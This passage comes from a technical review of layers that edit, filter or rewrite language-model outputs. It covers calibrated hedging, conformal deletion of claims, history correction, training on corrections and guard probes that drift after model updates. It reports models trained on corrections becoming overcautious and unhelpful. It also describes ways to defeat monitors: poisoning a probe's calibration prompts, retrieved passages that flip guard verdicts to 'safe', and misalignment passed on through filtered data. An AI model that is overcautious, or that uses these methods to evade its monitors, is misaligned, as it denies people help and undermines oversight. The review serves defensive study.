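$$\text{FD} = (\alpha + \beta)\cdot \text{KL}(S^{*} \,\|\, S)$$

*S* is the Beta distribution for the answer, *S*\* is the same distribution updated with the outcome, and KL measures the distance between them. The score is highest when readers agree that an answer sounds certain but it is wrong. The score fell in most cases, but for GPT-OSS-20B on MMLU, rewriting based on tone raised it from 0.58 to 1.12, even though calibration error fell from 0.152 to 0.128. The five models sounded only about six points too sure on MMLU, compared with 34 points on TruthfulQA, so the map had little error to learn from.

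The same three models set the strength of the phrases and judged the finished text, so part of the measured success may come from the models agreeing with themselves. Their ratings correlated well (0.85) with human ratings from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), but the models' instructions included examples from that dataset, which probably raised the correlation. The drafts were also at most one sentence long, and a long answer with a different level of certainty in each paragraph is harder to correct.

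### Training a model to report its own uncertainty

Another approach is to train the upstream model to produce a good confidence score and use the layer only for the wording. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) does this with small open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

They aim for faithful calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches its intrinsic confidence. They estimate intrinsic confidence by asking the same question 20 more times and checking how many of the new answers agree with each sentence of the original. Calibration in the usual sense compares confidence with accuracy, but this measure doesn't, so a model that repeats the same mistake 20 times and says it is certain would get full marks.

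The researchers first took the model's own answers, added the measured confidence after each sentence, and fine-tuned the model to write in that format. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 2,000 questions about films, books and people. The model wrote 32 answers to each question. Most of its reward came from giving confidence scores that matched the measured ones, with smaller rewards for correct answers, calibration against the truth and keeping to the format.

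The "metacognitive" part is an extra question. After each answer, the model predicts what share of its confidence scores will prove faithful. With *F*ₚ for the prediction and *F* for the actual share, the accuracy of this self-assessment is

$$Z = 1 - (F_p - F)^2$$

For answers whose confidence scores were already more faithful than average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + *Z*. A perfect prediction doubles that part, and a prediction of 0.9 when the actual share is 0.4 multiplies it by 1.75.

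On the researchers' main measure, perfectly faithful confidence scores 1, and confidence unrelated to the model's consistency scores about 0.5. Averaged over ten tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.60 before training, 0.72 after the warm-up alone, 0.77 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.84 with the metacognitive signal. After training, an editor model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, received the answer, the confidence scores and a choice of hedging phrases whose strength people had rated, and rewrote the answer without the numbers. The rewritten answers scored 0.82.

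The editor therefore preserved the gains from training but added nothing to them. Replacing the editor with GPT-5 mini or Qwen3 8B made little difference. Liu and colleagues didn't test the editor on an untrained model, so their results don't show how well editing would work by itself. It might work well if the editor received an accurate confidence estimate. An operator could ask the upstream model the same question 20 more times, measure how often the answers agree and pass that figure to the editor, much as Yeh and colleagues did. Training avoids the need for those extra answers, which matters for a product with heavy traffic, but it requires access to the weights.

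An answer can faithfully express a model's confidence even when that confidence is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. After full training, Llama 3.1 8B was right 41% of the time, and its intrinsic confidence had a Brier score of 0.26. Stating 41% for every answer would have scored better, at 0.24. Qwen3 8B did better than Llama. It was right 57% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.19, compared with about 0.25 for stating 57% for every answer.

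In one published example, the trained and edited Llama gave three answers when asked who produced the film *Compliance*. One named a person, and the other two named different companies. It hedged in all three, which rightly warned that the answer might be wrong, but a user would have seen only one of the names.

Nikas and colleagues instead trained for calibration against the truth. They found directions in a model's internal states that distinguish ambiguous sentences from clear rewrites, then fine-tuned the model while penalising changes in any other direction. On ambiguous open-ended questions, the calibration error of Llama 3.3 70B was 0.543 before training, 0.127 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.090 with the penalty. Adding a score map after training often improved calibration further, so an operator who can train a model may still want the layer.

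### Deleting doubtful claims under a guarantee

A hedge leaves a doubtful claim in the answer. An operator who wants to limit how often customers read something false can instead weaken or delete the claim. For instance, rather than naming the farm where Abraham Lincoln was born, an answer could give only the state, Kentucky. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to do this with a statistical guarantee.

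Their method splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score, and deletes every claim below a threshold. The guarantee comes from how the operator chooses the threshold. Suppose the operator has 99 past questions with known answers and wants at least 90% of edited answers to contain no false claim. For each past question, the operator finds the lowest threshold such that every remaining claim is true at that threshold and at any higher one. The operator then sorts these 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 90th.

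The proof is short. If the next question is like the past ones, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them. The chance that it falls no higher than the 90th is 90 in 100, and in that case the chosen threshold is strict enough. In general, with *n* past questions and a tolerated error rate *α*, the operator takes the threshold in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, and

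$$P(\text{no false claim remains}) \;\geq\; 1 - \alpha$$

This guarantee holds for any upstream model and any way of scoring claims. A scoring method that ranks claims poorly doesn't break the guarantee, but it makes the layer delete more true claims along with the false ones. An empty answer counts as correct, so a layer could meet the target by deleting everything.

Working with GPT-4, now an old model, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of fully correct answers while keeping most of the original claims. The share rose from 30% to 80% on FActScore, a test of short biographies, from 78% to 93% on general-knowledge questions, and from 75% to 95% on competition mathematics.

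The guarantee applies to the average across all questions, so it can hold even when answers to important questions are often wrong. Suppose 80% of a bank's customers ask about opening hours and 20% ask about fees, and the assistant is always right about opening hours. If half of the edited answers about fees contained a false claim, 90% of all answers would still be free of error, and the bank would have met its target.

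Deletion can also break an argument. If a layer removes the third step of a calculation, the fourth may still be true but no longer follow from the steps that are left. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method so that the remaining claims are coherent as well as factual.

The threshold is reliable only if new questions resemble the ones used to set it. The exact condition, called exchangeability, is that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their joint probability. According to *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), a change in how customers phrase their questions or a new upstream model can violate this condition. Score maps have the same weakness, so operators have to refit them when conditions change.

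### Do readers respond to the wording?

Calibrated wording is useful only if it changes what readers do. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* summarises experiments from 2024 and 2025 which found that how much people rely on a model depends on how confident it appears, and that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve their accuracy on a task. The opposite danger is that people rely too much on overconfident models, as the title of *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) indicates.

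This evidence suggests that a confidence editor has a reasonable chance of helping, but it concerns how confident a model appears, regardless of what produced the wording. A direct test would show people the same claims before and after editing, and count how often they accept wrong claims and reject right ones. Yeh and colleagues used language models in place of readers. Liu and colleagues asked people how natural, varied, helpful and suitable the hedging was. Their three annotators strongly preferred it to hedging from an earlier method that repeats stock phrases, but this doesn't show that it would have helped them make better decisions.

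Hedging could also backfire. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* reviews earlier results, including a finding that people trusted a model more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty. If the bank's assistant writes that the transfer fee is "probably £25", some customers will check, but others may think the assistant is being careful and trust the figure more. The paper also mentions that people tend to prefer answers that sound certain, so an operator who judges the layer by customer ratings might remove it even if it was preventing mistakes.

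### Acting on a confidence score

A model's stated confidence may also have little to do with its own behaviour. Liu and colleagues give indirect evidence of this in their faithfulness scores, which measure how well the certainty a model expresses matches how consistently it answers the same question. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with a prompt written to help them express uncertainty accurately. In those models, both since superseded, a confident tone was a weak sign that the model would give the same answer twice. Repeating an answer is much simpler than deciding to run a search or send a payment, so these scores don't show whether such decisions follow stated confidence.

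A confidence editor can't change whether the upstream model looks something up, because it softens sentences only after that step. The corrected probability affects a decision only if the operator builds it into a rule, such as consulting the fee schedule whenever confidence is below a set level. Nikas and colleagues similarly suggest using well-calibrated probabilities to decide when to ask the user for clarification or run a search instead of answering.

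For the 100 answers in the earlier example, calibration keeps such a rule from losing points, but only better ranking lets it gain any. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains 1 point and acting on a wrong one loses 2, so that acting is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds. At a stated confidence of 90%, the system acts on all 100 answers and loses 20 points (60 − 80). With the confidence corrected to 60%, it acts on none of them and breaks even. If a further check separates out the 50 answers that are right 90% of the time, the system acts only on those and gains 35 points (45 − 10).

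## Does rewriting outputs change how the model behaves later?

Rewriting a model's output doesn't change its weights, so the same prompt will keep producing the same kinds of drafts. An edit affects later behaviour only if the model reads the edited text in the conversation history, or if somebody trains a model on it. Researchers have measured both effects, and either can make the model worse.

### What the model reads next

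The conversation history is usually a chat model's only memory between turns (Barry and Hines, *Mutable Transcripts*, 2026), so a wrong answer left there can make later answers much less accurate. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues inserted wrong answers into conversations as if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had given them, then asked the same question again. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% on problems about shapes. On programming problems that the models had already failed once, it fell by 36% after five wrong answers.

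The models' stated opinions also shifted. On 56 controversial claims, they normally departed from their usual stance less than 5% of the time. They switched to the opposite view in 28% of responses when it appeared as their own earlier reply, and in 18% when the user expressed it.

Correcting the history can prevent some of this damage. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at the hundredth turn fell as that share rose, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the history had no errors.

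A real layer would help less than this, because it would miss some errors and spoil some correct answers. The benefit may also be smaller for models that reason before answering. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate at the hundredth turn when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, lost accuracy in tests by Nam and colleagues. The conversation history in those tests contained an answer to the same question the model faced, which may be harder to ignore than an old subtotal.

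Even a good earlier reply can make the model's later replies less varied. Nam and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro each of 95 open-ended questions 50 times and got an average of 49 different replies per question. When the history already contained one of those replies repeated five times, the average fell to eight. A rewriter's stock phrases might spread through a conversation in the same way, although the experiment used the models' own replies, not rewritten ones.

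### Correcting each sentence before the next

A layer can use this dependence on earlier text within a single answer. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to correct one sentence at a time. The upstream model writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the upstream model continues from the corrector's version. This repeats until the answer is complete.

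Write *y*ₜ for the draft of sentence *t*, *y′*ₜ for its corrected version, and *y′*₍<ₜ₎ for all the corrected sentences before it. The composition formula then applies to each sentence separately:

$$P(y'_t \mid x, y'_{<t}) = \sum_{y_t} P_{\text{upstream}}(y_t \mid x, y'_{<t})\; P_{\text{layer}}(y'_t \mid x, y'_{<t}, y_t)$$

When a layer corrects each sentence before the model writes the next, the model drafts from the corrected sentences as well as the prompt, so a correction changes the drafts that follow it. A layer that waits for the finished draft has no such effect, because that draft depends only on the prompt.

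One example problem asks for *a*³ + *a*⁴*b*² + *a*²*b*⁴ + *b*³, where *a* and *b* are the roots of *x*² − 4*x* + 5 = 0. The upstream model tries to use the formula linking the roots to the coefficients but states it wrongly, and it answers 10. When Stream Aligner corrects the formula as soon as it appears, the upstream model uses *a* + *b* = 4 and *ab* = 5 to reach the right answer, 154. A corrector that ran only after the full solution was written would have had to redo the whole calculation.

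This explains why the corrector can be small. A Stream Aligner with 2 billion parameters raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on math problems about as much as a 70-billion-parameter Aligner that corrected finished answers. But the gains were modest, at 3.5% with an 8-billion-parameter Stream Aligner and about 4% with a 70-billion-parameter one after 20 rounds of correction. The weaker Llama 3 8B gained more, 11.3% with the 8-billion-parameter corrector and 6.1% with the 2-billion-parameter one.

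The 2-billion-parameter Stream Aligner also improved the helpfulness of Llama2-70B-Chat by up to 41.2% and its harmlessness by up to 36.0%, measured by how often its answers beat the originals. In a separate test on prompts from the same collection, Ji and colleagues got gains of 17.8% and 5.5% from an Aligner of the same size. But after many rounds, helpfulness began to fall because the answers became too wordy, while harmlessness kept rising.

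Users also see the first words much sooner, since Aligner takes ten times as long to start answering. But the application must be able to give the upstream model the opening of a reply to continue, and not every commercial service allows that. The upstream models in these tests are now old, and Lou and colleagues don't report results for models that reason at length before answering.

### Shortening the history, or letting users edit it

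An operator can also shorten or remove earlier replies instead of correcting them. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations with four models, including GPT-5.2, and changed how much of the history the models could read. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often maintained or improved the quality of the next answer, as judged by GPT-5. Replacing the replies with a placeholder lowered quality slightly, and deleting the entire history lowered it a lot.

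Summaries work partly because about 36% of users' later messages made sense without the earlier conversation. Summaries can also stop a mistake from spreading. In one conversation, a user asked for code that groups data with UMAP, then asked to switch to t-SNE, another method. When the model could see its earlier reply, it carried over a setting that was wrong for t-SNE. Without that reply, it wrote correct code. But if a user writes "the second one is not working" about a list of references, the model needs to see the list, so an operator can't safely drop every reply.

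In Barry and Hines's prototype, the user decides what to rewrite by typing a request, such as changing a year from 2021 to 2022 throughout the conversation. A model then rewrites the whole history, including the user's own messages, and the new version replaces the old one. Seventeen people, most of them technology professionals, tried both this and an ordinary chat. They rated the editable version higher for clarity, confidence and ease of use, and were less inclined to start a new conversation when using it. These are impressions of the interface, so they don't show that the model's later answers were more accurate.

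Editing a model's earlier outputs may not change how it behaves later. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some models can tell, when asked, that somebody has inserted or replaced one of their earlier turns, though they rarely mention it unprompted. Models also often drift back towards the answer they would normally have given. A layer that corrects a strong tendency may therefore have to make the same correction again in the next turn.

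### When the history is cleaner than the facts

Correcting the history can backfire if the model has already acted on its mistake. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that look up values with tools and save them in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. The researchers stopped 319 runs after the agent had saved a wrong value, edited the history but left the wrong value in the grid, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They then measured how many of the next few unfinished entries ended up right.

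| Edit to the history | Entries that ended up right |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| An added note with no useful content | 51% |
| An added note giving the mistake and the correct value | 66% |
| The wrong action replaced by a correct one that never happened | 44% |

The last two edits both show the model the correct value, yet one helped and the other did more harm than leaving the history alone. A likely reason is that the model has no reason to recheck work recorded as finished. This can't be the full explanation, because about two-thirds of the loss came from entries that the edit didn't mention. The two edits also differ in where the value appears and who seems to have written it, so the experiment doesn't prove that honesty alone made the difference.

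A second experiment used simulated everyday apps, where an agent changes a database by writing code. The researchers varied whether a change had really happened and, independently, whether the history recorded success or failure.

| | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | 28% of tasks completed | 45% |
| The change is in place | 49% | 38% |

The model did better in both cases when the history was accurate. When the change added a record and the history wrongly reported failure, Claude Sonnet 5 added the record again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the history correctly reported success. The failure message also said that no data had changed, which may have encouraged the repeats.

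The bank's assistant faces the same risk. If a layer removes every trace of the mistaken £20 refund from the conversation, the money is still in the customer's account, but the assistant no longer has a record of it in the conversation. This is an inference, because Pakhomov and colleagues didn't test a deployed rewriting layer, but their results favour adding a truthful correction over replacing the record. However, an operator needs to know the right value to write that correction.

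### Training on corrected answers

None of these edits affects the next customer's conversation, but training the model on the layer's corrections can.

*Constitutional AI* is the best-known example. Bai and colleagues took the replies that their model had criticised and revised, and trained a model to produce them directly. With *x* for the original prompt, *y′* for the revised reply and *θ* for the weights, the loss is

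$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_{\theta}(y' \mid x)\right]$$

This formula leaves out the draft and the critique, so the model learns to give the revised reply directly, and the company no longer has to run the loop for each customer. Bai and colleagues also included ordinary helpful answers in the training data to keep the model useful. The trained model was less harmful than one trained only to be helpful, but more harmful than one trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harm. Reinforcement learning on another model's preferences between pairs of answers then reduced harm further, so the final model's behaviour doesn't show what the revisions achieved alone.

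Ji and colleagues measured the effect of corrections more directly. They had Alpaca-7B answer questions and Aligner correct the answers, then trained models on the results in three ways. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the corrected answers. The other two methods used pairs of answers, with each corrected answer treated as better than its draft. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which normally uses people's preferences, used these pairs to train a separate model to score answers, then trained the main model to score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the main model on the same pairs without a scoring model.

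The table shows the net win rate against the original model, averaged over two sets of prompts about harmful subjects. The top row is for the untrained model with Aligner attached as a layer.

| Model | Use of the corrections | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Layer only, no training | +36.6% | +58.9% |
| Alpaca-7B | Fine-tuning | +14.0% | +63.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | RLHF | −38.9% | +62.6% |
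| Alpaca-7B | DPO | −51.3% | +57.1% |
| Alpaca2-13B | Fine-tuning | +28.4% | +59.6% |
| Alpaca2-13B | RLHF | +21.6% | +43.9% |
| Alpaca2-13B | DPO | −9.6% | +68.4% |
| Alpaca2-70B | Fine-tuning | +8.2% | +61.6% |

After training, the model kept the safety improvement without the layer. But fine-tuning Alpaca-7B preserved less than half of the layer's helpfulness gain, and the models trained with RLHF and DPO were much less helpful than before. Ji and colleagues explain that these models became overcautious and gave little information in their answers. They also point out that safety is easier to improve because a model can always refuse.

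Repeating the process gave better results. Ordinary multi-round training can go wrong because the preference data comes from answers unlike those the model now writes, and the mismatch grows with each round. Ji and colleagues had Aligner correct the current model's answers before each round, so the new preference pairs stayed close to what the model was writing. Over three rounds of RLHF and DPO on Alpaca2-7B, safety improved and helpfulness rose every time. Without Aligner's corrections, three rounds made the model more helpful but left its answers unsafe. Alpaca2-7B had no prior safety training, so a modern model would probably gain much less.

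### Rewriting the text that a model first learns from

A rewriter can also work earlier, during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from huge collections of documents. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) tried this at Meta in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*. They split each document into a beginning and a 128-token continuation, and a rewriter replaced unsafe continuations with safe ones. The beginnings stayed the same, so the new model practised moving from unsafe text to a safe continuation. It would have missed that practice if they had deleted the unsafe documents instead.

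The researchers trained the rewriter to leave safe continuations unchanged, with a reward of 1 for an exact copy and 0 for any change. For unsafe continuations, the reward was the average of a safety score and a quality score from a judge model.

They then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. Training on rewritten text raised the average safety score from 85.2 to 96.7 but barely affected quality. The model's text beat that of an existing Llama model of the same size in 1.6% of comparisons, up from 1.3%. The safety score is hard to interpret when the writing is this poor, because nonsense is usually harmless. In another experiment, a model collapsed into producing meaningless but safe strings of words.

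Quality improved when a judge compared the rewrite with the new model's own attempt and the model was trained on the better of the two. The model then won 32.4% of comparisons and scored 97.5 for safety. In a separate experiment that continued training the existing Llama model, learning from rewrites alone raised safety from 76.9 to about 85. Safety reached 91.1 with a method that judged 16 of the model's own attempts, so that larger gain isn't evidence for rewriting.

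### Building in the safer answer

OpenAI's safe-completion training has the same goal as a safety rewriter but doesn't edit a draft at all. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI used it for GPT-5. The older method taught models to choose between complying and refusing, whereas this one scores the answer. During reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer and receives the reward

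$$R = h \times s$$

where *h* is a score for helpfulness and *s* a score for safety, each between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer earns nothing however useful it is, and a bare refusal earns little because it doesn't help. The model does best by giving whatever help is safe, or by explaining why it can't help and offering an alternative.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its older model o3, and trained two otherwise similar models, one with the old method and one with the new. The new method made models more helpful and safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and the remaining unsafe answers were less severe. The comparison between the two similar models is stronger evidence, since GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

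The upstream model keeps writing unsafe drafts when a rewriter edits its outputs, just as an agent may retry an action after being blocked. If the rewriter fails or someone switches it off, users get those drafts. Safe-completion training makes the model less likely to write them.

### What screened text can still carry

Training on corrected or filtered answers can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out everything but the numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

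Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers used a model that had become misaligned, or expressed harmful aims, after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists. A model trained on the filtered lists still gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, while models trained on lists from normal models almost never did.

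The effect generally appeared only when both models started from the same weights, and a short calculation suggests why. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that gave the first model, the teacher, its trait. Let *J* describe how a model's outputs on the training examples respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from those of the second model, the student, by about *J*Δ_T. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

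$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

where *η* is the size of the step. The student's change never points away from the teacher's, whatever subject the examples cover. If the two models start from different weights, the calculation no longer applies.

If a company filters its assistant's saved replies and trains a new model from the same base on what passes, the new model can still pick up a trait from the assistant, even when the filter has removed every objectionable sentence. A rewriter that changes only a few words might also leave the trait in the data, and a rewriter built from the same base might add traits of its own. Both claims about rewriters are inferences, because Cloud and colleagues tested filtering, not rewriting.

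*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A company that trains on corrected replies therefore needs to test how the resulting model behaves, even if every reply looks harmless.

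## What happens when the traffic or the underlying model changes?

When the traffic or the underlying model changes, a layer can miss more problems or damage more good answers while appearing to work normally. Most of the evidence concerns filters, whose thresholds can become unsuitable for the new conditions without causing an error message. Researchers have rarely tested rewriters on unfamiliar languages or subjects.

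### What can change, and what fails

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases an operator used to build and tune a layer and the cases the layer handles in use. It can affect the part of the layer that detects problems, the part that edits the text, or both.

| What changes | What can fail | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Topic or language | The detector blocks harmless text or misses harm; the editor loses meaning | Complaints from one group of users; clumsy or incomplete rewrites |
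| Policy | The detector and the editor both apply the old rules | Not at all, until somebody labels examples under the new rules |
| Added context, such as retrieved documents | The detector judges the same answer differently | The verdict changes when the operator removes the documents |
| Users and attackers, over time | The detector doesn't recognise new forms of harm | A gradual change in scores, or none if the new attacks score as safe |
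| Upstream model | The detector's threshold no longer fits; the editor changes drafts that were already right | A jump or fall in the share of answers blocked; final answers worse than the drafts |

By the break-even rule, a more accurate upstream model can make a useful editor harmful, even if the editor's recovery and harm rates stay the same. To detect this, the operator has to compare drafts with final answers on questions with known answers, and repeat the comparison after each upgrade.

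### A threshold that no longer fits

Suppose a filter's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for safe answers and 3 for unsafe ones. The filter blocks any answer that scores above 2.33. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*, the filter wrongly blocks 1 − Φ(2.33), or about 1%, of safe answers and catches 1 − Φ(2.33 − 3), or about 75%, of unsafe ones.

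Now suppose a model update moves every score by the same amount.

| Change in all scores | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers blocked | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 1.0% | 0.98 |
| Down by 0.5 | 57% | 0.2% | 0.98 |
| Up by 0.5 | 88% | 3.4% | 0.98 |

The ranking score here is the chance that a random unsafe answer outscores a random safe one. It stays the same because the update doesn't change the order of the answers. An operator who checked only this score would think nothing had changed.

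The number of blocked answers does change. If one answer in a thousand is unsafe, the filter blocks about 10,600 of every million answers before the update. After the update, it blocks about 2,900 if scores fall and about 34,500 if they rise. The operator could easily mistake a drop in blocked answers for a sign that the new model is safer, since the filter would also block less if the model wrote fewer unsafe answers.

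### What model updates do to probes

Updates affect probes most directly, because a probe reads the upstream model's internal states, which change with the weights. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later public version without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates to small open models that are now old, and repeated two on a second set of prompts, for 18 tests in all.

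The first nine tests mostly compared a base model with the version trained to follow instructions. The share of harmless prompts that were flagged at least doubled in eight of them. The other nine tests covered later updates, mostly between versions that already followed instructions. The share at least doubled in two of these tests and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also used different data and prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

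In the worst case, moving from the Mistral 7B base model to its instruction-following version raised the probe's false-flag rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the ranking score fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. A later Mistral update instead reduced the share of harmful prompts the probe caught from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the ranking score fell from 0.978 to 0.973. Even the small step from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B roughly tripled the false-flag rate.

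Updates meant to make a model safer may disturb its probe more than ordinary updates do. After Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25 steps on general instructions, the false-flag rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target, compared with 21 times after 25 steps on one set of safety data.

Some updates damage the ranking too. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four kinds of probe on two small models across 12 types of update. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the ranking score by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes related to refusal were the least. Probes that read answers lost at least as much as those that read prompts, so the problem also applies to output filters.

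A ranking check is worth running but isn't enough. Duan counts a probe as out of date if its ranking score falls by 0.05 or drops below 0.70, and none of Shire and Kim's 18 tests met either condition.

### Finding and repairing a bad threshold

An operator can detect most of these failures with a stored set of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim score the prompts before and after the update and use the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of each set of scores to estimate how much the false-flag rate has changed. With *T* for the threshold, and subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after, the estimate is

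$$G = \frac{1 - \Phi\big((T - \mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1 - \Phi\big((T - \mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

The check raises an alarm if *G* is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the worked example, *G* would be about 3.4 after the rise and 0.24 after the fall, so either change would trigger an alarm. The formula includes the standard deviation because real updates often widen or narrow the spread of the scores as well as shifting them.

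Across 156 combinations of update, test set and layer, the check flagged 91.8% of the cases where the false-flag rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 89.8% of the others. Duan's ranking criteria flagged only 1.9% of the cases with such a change. Counting how many stored prompts crossed the old threshold worked about as well as the check (it flagged 93.6% and cleared 88.6%), so an operator can start with the count.

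The repair is also simple. Shire and Kim rescored 1,000 stored harmless prompts and used the new scores to choose a new threshold, which brought the average false-flag rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02% in all nine of the first tests. If the update has weakened the probe's ability to detect harm, a new threshold can't restore it. For the Mistral base model, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the update and the threshold reset.

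The stored prompts need protection from tampering. A 1% target allows ten of 1,000 prompts to reach the threshold. When Shire and Kim added ten harmful prompts with very high scores, those ten used up the allowance, and the new threshold was higher than every harmless prompt's score. The probe then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Live traffic is a poor substitute for setting the threshold, even without tampering. In one test, harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic over the same period as the update. To keep flagging the same share of traffic, one method raised the probe's threshold, and the probe caught only 20.5% to 32.0% of harmful prompts. A wave of attacks could therefore make the filter miss a larger share of them.

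Duan proposes a different repair that converts the new model's internal states into approximations of the old ones so that the old probe can read them. Judged by ranking, which is Duan's standard, it fixed all 111 cases that needed repair. Shire and Kim tried two versions of it on their updates and fine-tuned models. The ranking remained good, but the false-flag rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one version and in 13 of 27 with the other. An operator who uses this repair still has to reset the threshold afterwards.

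A filter that reads only finished text scores a given text the same whichever model wrote it. Duan points out that this makes such filters easier to reuse. But a new model writes different text, and the filter may handle its style better or worse.

### Harmless documents that change the verdict

Many assistants look up documents and add them to the user's question before the model answers. The operator may also pass these documents to the filter. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these documents change the filter's verdict.

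The researchers collected 6,795 harmful questions and added five Wikipedia passages to each. Eight models gave about 54,000 answers to these longer questions. Five guard models then judged each answer twice, once with the plain question and once with the passages included. The verdict should have been the same both times because the answer was identical.

The passages changed the guards' verdicts on answers in 8.4% of cases on average, and in 5% to 15% depending on the guard. When the guards judged the questions instead, 10.9% of verdicts changed. Some changes correct a mistake, so the researchers checked 150 of the changed verdicts on answers by hand. In 64% of them, a correct verdict had become wrong. If that sample is typical, the passages made about 5.4% of all verdicts on answers wrong and corrected about 3.0%, which lowered accuracy by roughly 2.4 points.

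The passages tended to push the guards towards a verdict of "safe", possibly because encyclopaedic text makes whatever surrounds it look more innocent. For harmful questions, 72% of the changes in verdict were for the worse. For harmless questions that sound alarming, only 33% were for the worse, because many changes removed false alarms.

Adding a single passage caused most of the verdict changes, and adding more made little difference. Random passages also changed verdicts, though slightly less often than relevant ones for four of the five output guards. A guard's stability on questions poorly predicted its stability on answers. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the five on questions, with 24% of verdicts changing, but the most stable of the three Llama Guards on answers.

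She and her colleagues tried two remedies. Having GPT-OSS-120B reason for longer cut changed verdicts by only about 1.5 points on answers and 0.5 on questions. When told to ignore the documents, all five guards changed fewer verdicts when judging answers. When judging questions, though, four of the five had a larger share of their remaining changes go for the worse.

A more direct remedy is to send the documents only to a critic that checks facts, and not to a filter that checks for harm. This would avoid the effect that She and colleagues measured, but the filter couldn't catch harm that can be recognized only by reading the documents.

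The researchers also found no consistent pattern across upstream models. Answers from Gemma 7B, for example, produced the fewest changed verdicts with Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most with GPT-OSS-20B. An operator who switches models therefore has to retest even a filter that reads only text.

### New languages and policies

An unfamiliar language can cause false blocks as well as misses. A filter may learn to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger and block harmless messages in Arabic or Hindi. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training data designed to remove this shortcut. It also reports false blocks and missed harm separately across languages, since a single score could hide an increase in either.

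Some filters transfer well to languages they weren't trained on. The one in *CREST* (2025) beat other guard models in most of the widely spoken languages tested, including French, Italian and Portuguese, none of which were in its training data. In less common languages that were also missing from that data, its scores were close to those in languages it had trained on.

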